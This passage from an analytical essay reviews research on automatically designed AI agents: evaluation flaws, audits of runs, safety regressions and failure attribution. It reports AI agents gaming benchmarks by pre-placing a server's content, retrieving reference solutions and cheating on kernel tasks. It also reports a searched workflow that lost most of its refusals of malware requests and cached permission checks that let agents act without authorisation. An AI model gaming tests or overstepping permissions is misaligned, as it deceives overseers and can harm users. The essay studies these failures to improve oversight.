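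The ADAS results have a related problem, because Hu and colleagues chose their best ARC agents by test score, so luck could have raised the top score. If 25 agents all had a true success rate of 8%, the score of the best hand-designed agent, and each gave 300 answers, the luckiest would score about 11% on average. The published best was 13.7%, so luck of this size would account for about half of its lead over the hand-designed agent. This estimate is rough, because the answers aren't independent and the best hand-designed agent was also the highest of five.

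*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) raises a similar objection after new experiments with ADAS on graduate-level science questions. Validation accuracy often peaked early and then fell or levelled off, which suggests that the search was not steadily building on its discoveries. The researchers suspect that part of the original gains came from how Hu and colleagues evaluated their candidates, and conclude that ADAS depends more on "lucky" iterations than on improving designs.

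The same paper prints the final workflows that AFlow produced with GPT-5 on two benchmarks. Both are trivial ensembles, which generate several answers and combine them. This is obvious from reading the code, but the score alone wouldn't have ruled out a more sophisticated design.

Simple repetition may explain some other gains too. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared automated harness search with simpler methods that just use more computation on each task. Given similar budgets on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks for agents, the searched harnesses did no better than the simpler methods, and they carried over poorly to new tasks. Search did help on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, where building a harness for each task gave an 80% improvement over the search baseline.

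### Watching what agents do

Some audits read records of an agent's runs, which include the choices that the code leaves to the model. The developers of Ouroboros, a coding agent that helps to develop itself, checked its successful runs on Terminal-Bench this way. *Ouroboros* (2026) reports that one rewarded run had put content into a web server's folder in advance without completing the pipeline the task required. The developers removed that run from the score and found no access to test files or solutions in the other runs.

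A second check showed that both harnesses compared on SWE-bench Pro had reached reference material through web searches or the repository's history. The benchmark's task identifiers reveal which later change fixed the problem. The developers dropped every task on which either harness had reached the reference solution, and this reversed the conclusion drawn from the original gap between the two. A harness can reach such material without containing a suspicious line of code if it has a search tool and a model that looks things up.

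Reading such records takes a lot of time, so researchers increasingly have models do it. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), a test of how well AI agents can build other agents, compared an auditing agent with a human annotator. To get examples of cheating, the researchers first asked the models to cheat, but they nearly always refused. The researchers then withheld the key that the new agent needed to call its model, which made honest success very difficult. The auditing agent and the human agreed on all eight verdicts, though with so few cases the true rate of agreement could be as low as 63%. The auditing agent also caught attempts to cheat in ordinary runs.

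Auditors can also give agents a new opportunity to cheat and count how often they take it. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports such a test for successive agents in one lineage. Each agent had to write fast kernels, a task the search had not used to select agents, across 38 combinations of kernel and training context. A human-designed agent cheated in 39% of them. The rate fell along the discovered lineage, even though the search had never measured or rewarded honesty.

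That result seems to point the opposite way from the tampering study, in which findings accumulated as the lineages of the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents grew longer. But the two studies covered different systems, and the tampering study counted suspicious edits while the kernel test counted cheating on a task. The kernel test also can't show which edits caused the change in behaviour. Running a similar behavioural test on successive ancestors of the final Hyperagents agents would show whether the versions with more tampering findings cheat more often.

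## Can a workflow that looks harmless make an agent less safe?

The audits of released runs looked for edits that break a rule, but an edit can make an agent less safe while breaking no rule and raising the score honestly. In one experiment, an automatically designed workflow removed most of its model's earlier refusals. In another, a search made a permission check use fewer resources, but the new check became wrong when the service around it changed. A programmer could read both programs and say what they do, but the danger came from the model in the first case and from the environment in the second.

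### Three answers and a combiner

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) used AFlow to design a workflow for programming tasks. The model was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and the search started from a workflow with a single model call. The search scored each candidate on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. After 20 iterations, accuracy on the validation exercises had risen from 81.6% to 93.3%. In outline, the best workflow was:

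```
a = model(task)
b = model(task)
c = model(task)
return model("choose the most consistent solution", a, b, c)
```

Shao and colleagues then tested the starting and final workflows on RedCode-Gen, a safety benchmark of 160 requests for malicious code such as ransomware. GPT-4o graded the answers, and an answer counted as a refusal only if it clearly declined and contained no code. The request counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

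| Outcome | Starting workflow | Final workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 36.3% (58 requests) | 5.6% (9) |
| Successful attack | 54.4% (87) | 83.1% (133) |
| Neither | 9.4% (15) | 11.3% (18) |

HumanEval contains no harmful requests, so the score that guided the search could not reflect this change. If anything, the score favours a combiner that skips refusals, because a refusal never solves an exercise.

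Shao and colleagues attribute the result to the combiner's preference for detailed answers. In their main example, the user requests a program that takes orders from a remote server and sends spam. All three answers comply, but two only print a message as if they were contacting the server, while the third really connects to it. A majority vote would have favored the two similar answers. The combiner chose the third, on the grounds that it was the most consistent with the description of the function. A reader of the workflow could easily assume that "most consistent" meant agreement among the answers.

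This probably happened in other cases too, but it explains only a small part of the rise in successful attacks. Among answers that were not refusals, the share of successful attacks was 85% before the search (87 of 102) and 88% after it (133 of 151). If that share had stayed at 85%, the drop in refusals alone would have raised the overall success rate to about 80%. So the main thing to explain is why refusals became less common.

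### Can the combiner account for the lost refusals?

Suppose that each of the three attempts refuses with probability $p = 0.363$, independently of the others, and that the combiner prefers any answer to a refusal. The workflow then refuses only if all three attempts do:

$$p^3 = 0.363^3 \approx 4.8\%$$

That is close to the observed 5.6%. The same calculation gives very different results for other combiners:

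| How the combiner treats refusals | Refusal rate of the workflow |
|---|---|
| Refuses only if all three attempts refuse | 4.8% |
| Follows the majority | 30.0% |
| Refuses if any attempt refuses | 74.2% |

In all three cases, a diagram of the workflow would show the same three boxes feeding into a fourth. The workflow could be much less safe than a single call or much safer, depending on what the model does in the fourth box.

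The match with 5.6% is less convincing than it looks, though, because the attempts were probably not independent. Shao and colleagues ran the safety test at a temperature of 0.1, where a model tends to give nearly the same answer each time. If the three attempts always agreed, the combiner would have only one answer to choose from, and the refusal rate would stay at 36.3%.

Requests also differ in how often a model refuses them, which raises the expected rate of refusal on all three attempts. For example, suppose the model always refuses 18% of the requests and refuses the others 22% of the time. It still refuses about 36% of single attempts, but it refuses all three attempts for about 19% of requests. With 160 requests, the margin of error around 5.6% runs from about 3% to 10%, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

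A second result also doesn't fit the simple explanation. Shao and colleagues added a sentence to the combiner's instructions telling it to avoid unsafe or harmful solutions. Refusals rose only from 5.6% to 13.1%, and successful attacks fell from 83.1% to 77.5%. If the attempts had been independent, about 74% of requests would have produced at least one refusal for the combiner to choose. Either the new sentence had little effect on the combiner, or the combiner rarely received a refusal, as in the printed spam example, where it received none.

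Changed prompts could explain both results, because AFlow edits prompts as well as code. For example, *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism*, a 2025 paper on agents for specialised fields, prints several prompts that AFlow generated along with the code of a workflow. Shao and colleagues do not report whether their search changed the instructions for the three answer-writing calls. If new instructions pressed the model harder to produce code, it might have refused less often on each attempt than before.

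Other results in the same paper make this plausible. One experiment used a different harness, which stores memories of past tasks. Before any memories were stored, the same Qwen model refused 46.3% of the RedCode-Gen requests, ten points more than in AFlow's starting workflow. A larger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, refused 99.4% of the requests on its own, but only 54.4% when its prompt included notes that an agent had written while fixing ordinary software bugs. Harmless text in a prompt can therefore have a large effect on refusals, even without a combiner.

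Running one of the final workflow's answer-writing calls alone on the 160 requests, with its final prompt, could show which of the two explanations is right. If the call refused about 36% of them, the combiner would be responsible for the drop, whereas a refusal rate of about 6% would point to the prompt.

### What would a reader have needed to know?

A careful reader could have predicted that the workflow might return fewer refusals, because it queries the model three times and has no rule for handling refusals, so the combiner can ignore them. But the reader would have had to think about malware while reviewing a workflow for programming exercises, and to know that the model refuses only some requests.

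To predict the size of the drop, the reader would also need to know the refusal rate for each request, how much repeated attempts agree, and which responses the combiner tends to favor. All three are properties of the model, and the quickest way to learn them is to run the workflow on harmful requests.

The same workflow would also do less damage with a model that refuses more reliably. If a model refuses 99% of harmful requests, it refuses on all three of three independent attempts 97% of the time. The failure rate triples from 1% to 3%, but most requests still end in a refusal.

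### Do other harnesses have the same effect?

Shao and colleagues tested one final workflow with one model that is now old, so their experiment shows that this can happen but not how often. Two later studies measured more broadly how harnesses affect safety. Neither repeated the AFlow experiment, and both used harnesses designed by people.

The first, *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), found an effect in the same direction but much smaller. It tested models that handle images as well as text. On all three sets of harmful requests, every model failed to refuse more often when it had tools, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. The failure rate of Claude Opus 4.6, which refused most reliably without tools, rose from 13.6% to 18.1%.

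*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared direct calls to six models with three kinds of harness, in 60,112 scored evaluations. ReAct, in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, and a harness with several cooperating agents each changed the average safety score by less than one point. Map-reduce, which splits a question into parts, sends them to separate model calls and merges the replies, lowered the average score by 7.3 points.

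The effects differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. On questions that test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Nobody could have predicted from the harness alone which model would improve and which would get worse.

Gringras found a mechanism that a reader could look for. When map-reduce split up a multiple-choice question, it usually dropped the answer options, so most of the model calls received an open question instead. In a separate experiment, changing the question format shifted the measured score by about 5 to 20 points on three of the benchmarks, so part of the apparent loss of safety may come from how the benchmarks measure safety.

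These results count against any general rule that more elaborate workflows are less safe. They don't contradict the AFlow experiment, though, because Gringras measured bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal of harmless requests, and did not ask for malware.

### A permission check that stops being correct

The environment can also make harmless code dangerous. Shao and colleagues describe an agent that wrote a tool to make one folder match another by copying files across and deleting any that the original folder didn't have. That was right for its first task, copying all settings from a development system to a test system. The agent then reused the tool to update one file in a live system, where the tool would have deleted all the other settings.

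In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of failure systematically. A language model repeatedly edited a small program that performed protected actions, such as returning private data, on request. The program was correct at the start and called no model. The language model's task was to make it run more efficiently without changing what it did.

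A full permission check costs 12 units, while asking for the version number of a token (the record that grants permission) costs one. The protected action also costs one. An obvious saving is to *cache* the decision, which means storing it for reuse:

```
original program, for each request:
    if check_permission(token): act

cheaper program, for each request:
    if version(token) is not saved_version:
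        saved_decision = check_permission(token)
        saved_version = version(token)
    if saved_decision: act
```

The original program uses 130 units for ten consecutive permitted requests with the same token. The other program uses about 33 because it makes the full check only once.

The cache is correct as long as permission can't change without a change in the version number. If $v(t)$ is the token's version at time $t$, the condition is

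$$v(s) = v(t) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{allowed}(s) = \text{allowed}(t)$$

for any two times $s$ and $t$. At first the service met this condition, and the cheaper programs passed every test.

After four rounds of editing, the researchers changed the service. In one version of the experiment, they made permission depend on an upstream grant. Suppose a manager delegates access to a file to an assistant, and the company then revokes the manager's access. The assistant should lose access too, but the version number of the assistant's token stays the same. The original program checks the current permission every time and denies access. The caching program finds the version number unchanged and applies its old decision. In the other version, someone could reclassify a resource above the token's clearance, again without changing the token.

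The researchers ran 72 searches, 24 with each of three editing models. Of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 became unsafe after the change, performing actions without permission. Those edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended instead to leave permitted work unfinished. The programs edited by Qwen3 Coder remained correct, as did all the original programs.

In a separate experiment where the rules did not change, GPT-5.6 Sol was the only one of the three models whose selected programs never performed an unauthorised action, and Qwen3 Coder did worst. GPT-5.6 Sol's results therefore shouldn't be read as a sign of careless programming. It may have found savings that were valid under the old rules and relied on them more heavily than the other models did, although the study doesn't test this explanation.

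### How old scores kept unsafe programs running

Once the new tests exposed the failure, the editing models usually fixed it on the next attempt. Whether the system then used the fixed version depended on how it chose among stored programs.

Zhang and colleagues examined this using parts of two existing search systems, OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine. They ran 48 searches and changed the permission rules after the eighth iteration. When the system ranked programs by the scores from their first test, it kept choosing an unsafe program in 22 of the 48 searches until the search ended at iteration 100. In all 22, the archive also contained a correct program.

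In one of these searches, the system chose a program from iteration 3 with a recorded score of 0.108, which would have been zero under the new rules. The archive already contained correct programs from iterations 9 and 13, but they ranked below it because of its outdated score. When the researchers re-scored the archive, the system switched to the program from iteration 13 before the editing model had written anything new.

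To measure the benefit of re-scoring, they continued each search from iteration 20 to iteration 60, once with the old scores and once with updated ones. They tested the resulting programs on the study's main tests and on independent tests that combined events in new ways.

| Programs out of 48 | Old scores | Updated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe on the main tests | 22 | 0 |
| Fully correct on the main tests | 7 | 48 |
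| Unsafe on the independent tests | 25 | 3 |
| Fully correct on the independent tests | 6 | 43 |

Re-scoring solved most of the problem, but how well it works depends on the quality of the tests and on which programs the system re-scores. In the 72 earlier searches, re-scoring only the program that the model would edit next left all 22 unsafe programs in use, while re-scoring the program that would run removed all 22, at least on the main tests.

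### Going back to an earlier version

People can easily undo changes to an agent's code, but an earlier version is not necessarily safe under new rules. In the 72 searches, the researchers looked up the most recent program that had passed all the old tests. Under the new rules, 20 of these programs were unsafe and 15 made other mistakes.

*Validated rollback* deals with this by testing earlier versions under the current rules and running one that passes. If none passes, the system stops acting until the editing model produces a working repair. All 72 searches with validated rollback ended with a correct program. The searches that just kept editing the current program under the new tests did too, because the repairs came quickly.

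Rollback, which restores the original program, matters more when repairs fail. Some systems keep running the current program if every proposed replacement fails its tests, even if the current program has failed too. The researchers found 14 cases of this among programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In all 14, the unsafe behaviour continued when the current program was kept and ended when the original was restored.

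The safer methods saved less, but their savings were still substantial. In the study's largest experiment, the rules stayed the same and each method ran 288 searches of 12 rounds. Editing for cost, with only partial tests in the first three rounds and no rollback, cut running costs by 60.9% on average, but only 193 of the 288 final programs were fully correct. With validated rollback, all 288 were correct and the saving was 43.5%. Full testing from the first round did equally well without rollback.

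These savings don't include the cost of the tests. With tests included, validated rollback was still about 35% cheaper than the original program if each version handled 100 batches of work, but it cost more than the original if each version handled only one batch.

The researchers built these tasks themselves, chose the rule changes and supplied a correct starting program, so the failure rates can't be applied directly to agents in use. In a more realistic test, agents served airline and retail customers while the search edited the agents' notes and selection of past messages. Some agents proposed actions after a customer had withdrawn permission, but they did so about as often before the search as after it.

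### Could a reader have caught the bad caches?

A reader could not have predicted the delegation failure from the program alone, because the program was correct when the editing model wrote it. At most, a reader could have found the assumption behind the cache, that permission never changes without a new version number. The people who run the service can still use that assumption to identify which changes would make the program unsafe.

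Some of the other faults were visible in the code. One program, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the access-control library Casbin, contains this check:

```
# Quick epoch check - if epoch matches, nothing changed anywhere
if cache['epoch'] == cached_epoch:
```

The "epoch" is a number that should reveal changes anywhere in the system. But the program compares two numbers from its own memory, so a match can't show that nothing has changed since it saved them. A reader who checked where the numbers came from could have seen that the comment was wrong. The program became unsafe after a change to the access rules, but it stayed in use because of its old score until the search ended at iteration 40.

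Another program passed all the main tests after re-scoring but failed the independent ones. It stored a separate decision for each request but only one version number for all of them. If permission changed and the program then checked request A, it updated the shared number, which made its old decision on request B look current. A reader could find this fault by following two requests through the code, without knowing the new rules.

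To foresee the delegation failure, the reader would have needed to know how the service's design would change. The engineers who add delegation know this, but they may not know that an agent relies on the version number, or think to look at its code.

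## Does readable code make it easier to find out why an agent failed?

Readable code helps most in debugging an agent when the program crashes or the workflow's logic is faulty. When the model gives a wrong or unsuitable answer, people need a log of the run to find the mistake. Even with a log, the best methods of 2026 identify the decisive step in only about a third to a half of naturally occurring failures.

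### Three failures in one run

Suppose an agent much like the self-reflection agent is asked what 60 pens cost if pens come in packs of 12 for £3. The solver correctly answers £15. The critic finds no errors and returns the verdict "True." with a full stop. The loop ends only on the exact text "True", so the agent runs the solver again. This time the solver counts 60 pens as six packs and answers £18. The critic's next reply contains no verdict, and the program crashes when it tries to read one.

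| Failure | Visible in the code | Visible in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | The line that reads the verdict and makes no allowance for a missing one | The error message, which points to that line |
| Fault in the logic | The comparison with the exact text "True" | The full stop, and a retry straight after an approval |
| Model's mistake | Nothing | The wrong number of packs |

A programmer can't tell from the code or the log why a model that had just found the right number of packs got it wrong on the second attempt. The log may include the model's written reasoning, but that is also model output and may not describe what led to the answer. The programmer can still experiment, for example by repeating the call 50 times to see how common the mistake is, or by removing the words "try again" to see whether they cause it.

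This fault is hard to spot without both the code and the model's output. The code shows a strict comparison, which works until a model adds a full stop to its output. Other faults, such as the ARC agent losing its expert reviews, are visible in the code before anyone runs it.

The programmer would notice the crash first, and the obvious repair is to treat a missing verdict as "False". The agent would then finish its run and might well return £18, still failing but now without an error message.

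### Why crashes are the easy case

When a Python program crashes, its error message gives the type of error, the line where it happened and the chain of function calls that led there. A programmer with the source code can go straight to that line. But *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can also fail silently because of an early bad decision whose consequences appear only many steps later.

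Meta Agent Search makes good use of crashes but little use of anything else, because its repair step runs only after a crash and the meta agent otherwise receives only a score. In the pens example, the meta agent would probably repair the missing verdict and then receive a slightly lower average score, with nothing to show that the full stop caused the problem. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that numerical scores miss a lot of information, and they propose having the meta agent analyse detailed logs in future work.

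Some faults can't be found by reading the agent's code. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a benchmark that plants faults at the boundaries between an agent and its tools, its model and other agents, without changing the agent's logic. One planted fault is a failed tool call, which leaves an error status in the log. Others delay another agent's reply by about 15 seconds or send a task to the wrong agent.

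### Which step caused the failure?

*Failure attribution* means identifying which component of an agent system caused a failure, and at which step. The 2025 Who&When benchmark measures how well a method does this on 184 failed runs, each labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. The benchmark paper tests three ways of using a language model to identify them: showing it the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time, or having it repeatedly narrow the log down by half.

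The early results were poor. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites accuracies of 51% to 54% for naming the agent at fault and about 13% for naming the step. Naming the step is harder because a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent, if the same agent took both the chosen step and the faulty one.

Chen and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable:

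$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{every possible continuation after step } t \text{ fails}\}$$

In the pens example, this definition makes the critic's last reply, the one without a verdict, the decisive step. Until then the run could still have succeeded, because the solver could have repeated £15 after the agent rejected the approved answer, and the critic could have caught the mistake after the solver wrote £18. But the most useful repair is to the comparison with "True", two calls earlier. An attribution method could therefore get a perfect score on this run and still direct the programmer to the wrong place.

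Experts don't always agree on the step either. Chen and colleagues had annotators label runs independently, and their agreement was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators then settled the uncertain cases together.

### The best results of 2026

Step accuracy on the original Who&When runs has risen to 50.0% with DuoTrace, a filter used in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). DuoTrace learns what successful runs look like, then scores every step of a failed run by how unusual it is. It keeps the most unusual fifth of the steps, along with the steps directly before and after each one in the chain of calls. A language model then diagnoses the failure from this shortened log.

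The filter raised step accuracy from 41.9% to 50.0% for CORRECT, an existing attribution method, and from 16.3% to 29.9% for GPT-5. Leaving out most of the log helped every method in the comparison. For hand-built systems with longer runs, the best combination still found the right step in only 31.0% of failures.

*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure. Its method finds the step without a language model, by counting words and word fragments in each step and learning from labelled runs which of two steps is more likely to be the decisive one. It found the exact step in 90.9% of text runs from Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, but in only 27.1% of runs from TraceElephant, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues.

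Of the two benchmarks, TraceElephant collects failures that occurred naturally. *Who&When Pro* describes a pipeline that replays a successful run exactly up to some point, injects an error and lets the run continue. This produces 12,326 failed runs with known causes, but the injection can leave marks unrelated to the error itself.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found such marks in the two text systems in Who&When Pro that record the agent's reasoning. They trained a simple word-based classifier that scored each step without seeing the task or the rest of the run. From the reasoning alone, it found the injected error in 100% of runs from one system and 95.2% from the other. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, found the error in 58.8% of the first system's runs.

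That system also stops recording reasoning after the injected error, so a rule that always picks the last step with reasoning is right 99.7% of the time. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%. When the researchers filled in plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models lost 31 to 99 percentage points, while models without this training lost at most 9.

A different benchmark, AFTraj, contains both injected and natural errors. A word-based classifier that saw only the current step found 65.7% of the injected errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 did slightly better on natural errors (54.5%) than on injected ones (48.1%). High scores on injected errors are therefore weak evidence that a method can debug real agents.

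*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) proposes a simple correction, which is to subtract the accuracy of the best rule that looks only at a step's position:

$$L = \text{accuracy of the method} - \text{accuracy of the best position rule}$$

Each position rule always picks the first, the middle or the last step. The best of these rules is right 8.7% of the time on TraceElephant, and RecordRoute beats it by about 18 percentage points. That advantage disappeared when Duan and colleagues tested RecordRoute on Who&When Pro runs from agent frameworks it had not seen in training. It found 49.0% of errors overall, compared with 49.4% for always picking the last step.

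RecordRoute can still give a person a shortlist of steps to check. On 126 natural failures from Who&When, its top three choices included the labelled step 77.8% of the time. But these runs average about nine steps, so three choices cover about a third of the run. Always choosing the first three steps would include the labelled step 51.6% of the time.

### Did access to the code help?

DuoTrace and RecordRoute diagnose failures from logs, and neither study tests whether the agent's code would improve the diagnosis. Chen and colleagues come closest with TraceElephant, a collection of 220 failed runs from three agent systems. It records the input and output of each model call and includes the task, the agents' prompts and tools, the design documents and the implementation code. The researchers gave all of this to a coding agent, asked it for the cause of each failure, and then repeated the test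 with parts of the information missing.

| Information | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Without the background package | 57% | 23% |
| Without the inputs to model calls | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

Removing the background package lowered step accuracy by seven points, or about 15 of the 220 runs. The researchers removed the whole package at once, so their result doesn't show how much of the drop came from losing the code. The prompts or the task description might account for most of it. The inputs to the model calls made a larger difference, at eleven points.

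Readable code could sometimes help reconstruct model inputs that were not recorded. A harness builds each prompt from what has happened so far, so a programmer with the code and a full record of earlier outputs and tool results can often work out what the model saw. The programmer needs the exact version of the code that ran, and the harness must always build the same prompt from the same history. The ARC agent does not meet the second condition because it puts the words of its feedback in an unpredictable order.

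Chen and colleagues also had their method test whether a suspect step caused the failure by rerunning the system from that step with something changed. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, which means the method found the right step in about seven more runs. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes DoVer, a system that similarly changes an intermediate state and checks whether the failure goes away. These methods need runnable code, but it doesn't have to be readable.

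All these figures assume that the method is given the correct answer to the task. Without it, step accuracy with reruns fell to 27.6%. Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several specialists. In Magentic-One runs, the method found 8% of the decisive steps that occurred in the first third and 52% of those in the last third. An early planning mistake may look reasonable until a later step depends on it.

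### What do agent searches gain from diagnosis?

A diagnosis may not have to be very accurate to be useful. *AgenTracer* (Zhang et al., 2026) trained a model to trace failures. Its feedback improved existing multi-agent systems by 4.8% to 14.2%, although the model identified the right step in only 32.1% of Who&When runs in the DuoTrace comparison.

Earlier agents' code and scores seem to help a search much less. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* found that an ADAS-style meta agent got worse results when it saw every earlier design than when it saw only the seven hand-designed agents it started from. The average test scores on four benchmarks were 52.2 and 55.9. When it saw the seven best designs so far, the average was 55.2.

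The evidence for this is weak, because each average is based on three runs and most of the gap comes from maths (41.2 against 51.8). The difference was under two points on the other three benchmarks. But if the meta agent had been learning much from earlier agents' code, the full archive should have given it a clear advantage.

Execution logs contain information that scores leave out, but someone still has to interpret each failure. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, warn that a single failed run mixes one-off model errors with lasting faults in the harness. This may help explain He's finding that changes in the Darwin Gödel Machine, each prompted by the log of one failed task, fixed that failure no more often than chance.

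Shah and Kathrotia suggest comparing several attempts at the same task to tell whether the harness or the model caused a failure. The harness is at fault if the model identifies the right fix, or solves the task on at least one attempt, but a run fails because a tool rejected the format of an edit or the harness dropped an earlier instruction. If the tools work, the model receives all the information it needs, and every attempt fails on the substance of the task, the likely cause is a limit of the model, and the search should not change the harness.

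By this rule, the pens failure is a harness failure, since the solver had already found the right answer. Readable code makes the rule easier to apply, because a programmer who knows that the harness shortens its history can check whether an instruction was lost in the shortening. The boundary between model and harness failures is not sharp, though. Frequent arithmetic mistakes are a limit of the model, but a harness with a calculator could work around them.

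*ADIAS* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) builds its search around something like a software team's bug tracker. After each round, a diagnostic agent reads the latest logs and reports what went wrong, with evidence. The system matches each problem to an existing entry or opens a new one. Each entry holds the evidence, the attempted repairs and their results, and a status, which changes to "regressed" if a fixed problem comes back. The optimiser chooses a few problems to work on and an earlier agent to start from. It changes at most three components of the harness per round, which makes it easier to tell what each repair did.

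On five benchmarks of interactive tasks, ADIAS averaged 78.4, against 62.6 for the next best method, a version of Hyperagents. The researchers also removed or replaced parts of ADIAS and measured the average score on three of the benchmarks:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 88.8 |
| No diagnosis after each round | 72.5 |
| Raw archive instead of the tracker | 52.7 |
| Tracker kept, but always starts from the best-scoring agent | 73.8 |
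| Tracker kept, but always starts from the latest agent | 54.5 |

The raw archive still contained the code, scores, logs and diagnostic reports of earlier agents. This gave the optimiser far more to read than the meta agent had in ADAS, but the raw-archive version was the worst in the table. In TextCraft, a crafting game, its agents kept failing because they wrote "get quartz" where the game expected "get 1 quartz". The optimiser rewrote prompts and rules for choosing commands over several rounds but did not identify the missing number as the cause. With the tracker, it identified the recurring command failure and added code to put commands into the right form.

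The benefit of diagnosis varied a lot between benchmarks. Without it, the score fell from 94.0 to 63.4 on household tasks and from 91.0 to 76.0 on TextCraft, but only from 81.3 to 78.1 on customer service. The customer service difference is a single task if there were 32 test tasks, as the scores suggest. Search results also vary from run to run, and the comparison gives one score per version without a margin of error. The drop from 88.8 to 52.7 is probably too large to be due entirely to chance.

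Selecting parts of the log also helped in the attribution studies. DuoTrace improved diagnosis by cutting the log, and RecordRoute identified the kind of error more accurately from one selected step than from the whole run. Chen and colleagues found that missing information hurts diagnosis, so a shorter log must still include the relevant steps and what the model saw at each of them. In nearly all of these experiments, a model or another program read the logs, and people may handle long logs better or worse than models do.

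### Is code easier to debug than a graph or a prompt?

Hu and colleagues give easier debugging as a reason to search in code rather than in other search spaces. None of these studies tests that claim, because none measures how quickly or how often people or models find the same fault in an agent written as code, as a graph and as a prompt.

The ADIAS experiments compare searches that edit different things, but only by task score. SkillOpt, which edits a text document of instructions, averaged 20.4. A method that edits predefined components of the harness averaged 53.9. Three methods that can edit all of the code averaged 40.0 (Meta-Harness), 62.6 (the version of Hyperagents tested) and 78.4 (ADIAS). Being able to edit code may have helped, but those three scores vary so widely that how a search organises its evidence probably matters at least as much.

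In a similar comparison on SWE-bench Lite, Shah and Kathrotia report that changing the harness one module at a time, and testing each change before accepting it, worked better than revising prompts or rewriting the whole harness. This suggests that code is easier to improve in small, separate parts, but they, too, measured tasks solved rather than faults found.

A fair test would be hard to design because the same fault can't always exist in every form. A basic graph without conditions could not contain the comparison that rejected "True." because of its full stop, so its users would never have to debug it. Code lets a search introduce more kinds of fault, but it also allows more dependable repairs. A programmer can make the comparison ignore punctuation, which works whatever punctuation the model adds. Someone who can edit only the prompt can add an instruction to leave out the full stop,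 but the critic may still include it. A test that only timed how long people take to find a given fault would not measure how many faults each form tends to contain or how many of them people can repair permanently.

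## Does it matter that the code was written by a model people do not understand?

Python runs a program the same way whoever wrote it, so authorship doesn't change what an agent's code does. It can matter to people checking the code, because they also have to decide whether the code does what somebody wanted. In a November 2026 experiment, people found more faults in programs they had helped produce than in programs they had never seen. This is evidence that familiarity matters, but it doesn't show that a model's code is harder to check than code written by a stranger.

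### The argument over authorship

The argument for ignoring authorship is that whether code has a fault depends on the code, not on who wrote it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes harness changes as "persistent and externally inspectable", so a reader can examine a change without access to the model that wrote it. Code review also works for code written by people, even though reviewers don't understand how their colleagues' brains produce it.

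The best agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine found for SWE-bench contains a fault of this kind. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the agent's code does this:

```
on the error "input is too long":
    messages = summary of older messages + last two messages
    call this function again with messages
```

If the last two messages are too long by themselves, every retry fails the same way, and the function keeps calling itself until Python or the run's time limit stops it. A reader can find this bug without knowing anything about the model that wrote the code.

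However, whether code is faulty often depends on what it is meant to do. Another function in the same agent is meant to reject attempts that change only test files, since editing the tests doesn't repair the software. It treats a file as a test if its path starts with "tests/" or "test_", or ends with "_test.py". A path such as "package/tests/test_io.py" meets none of these conditions, so the function would accept an attempt that changed only that file.

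To see the problem, a reader has to know what the function is for and where Python projects keep their tests. It also helps to know which projects the search uses to test its agents. It tests each new agent first on Django and Sphinx, which keep their tests in a top-level "tests" folder. Astropy, which puts many tests inside its package folders, appears only among the extra tasks for the best agents. A reviewer who knew that a colleague had only worked on Django would look for the same mistake in that colleague's code.

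Reviewers can build up similar knowledge about models. Van Stein and Kotthoff (2025) found in *Code Evolution Graphs* that different models have different coding "styles" when they design algorithms. *SlopCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark paper on how agents' code degrades as they extend it, cites a study in which the most common flaws in model-written code were redundant steps, duplication and unnecessary conditionals. Reviewers can learn to look for these without understanding the model's parameters, although they may have to learn again when a new model replaces it.

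Asking the author about a strange line of code is less useful when the author is a model. A colleague who wrote the line can often say what it is for. A model will answer the same question, but in a new session it has no memory of writing the line. Unless it has a record of its earlier work, it can only interpret the code as any other reader would.

### What can a written rationale tell a reader?

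In some searches, the model records its reasons before it writes the code. The meta agent in ADAS, for example, starts with a "thought", which can at least influence the code, unlike an explanation written afterwards. But the code may then change while the thought stays the same. The meta agent can revise both during its first review. For the second review, and for each of up to five repairs after a crash, the prompts that Hu and colleagues print include an instruction to repeat the previous thought. The final thought can therefore be six revisions older than the code.

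In the Darwin Gödel Machine, OpenAI's o1 model proposes each change and Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes the code, so the proposal can't be a record of Claude's reasons. A reader can use it to check whether the code makes the proposed change, but not to explain the choices the proposal left open.

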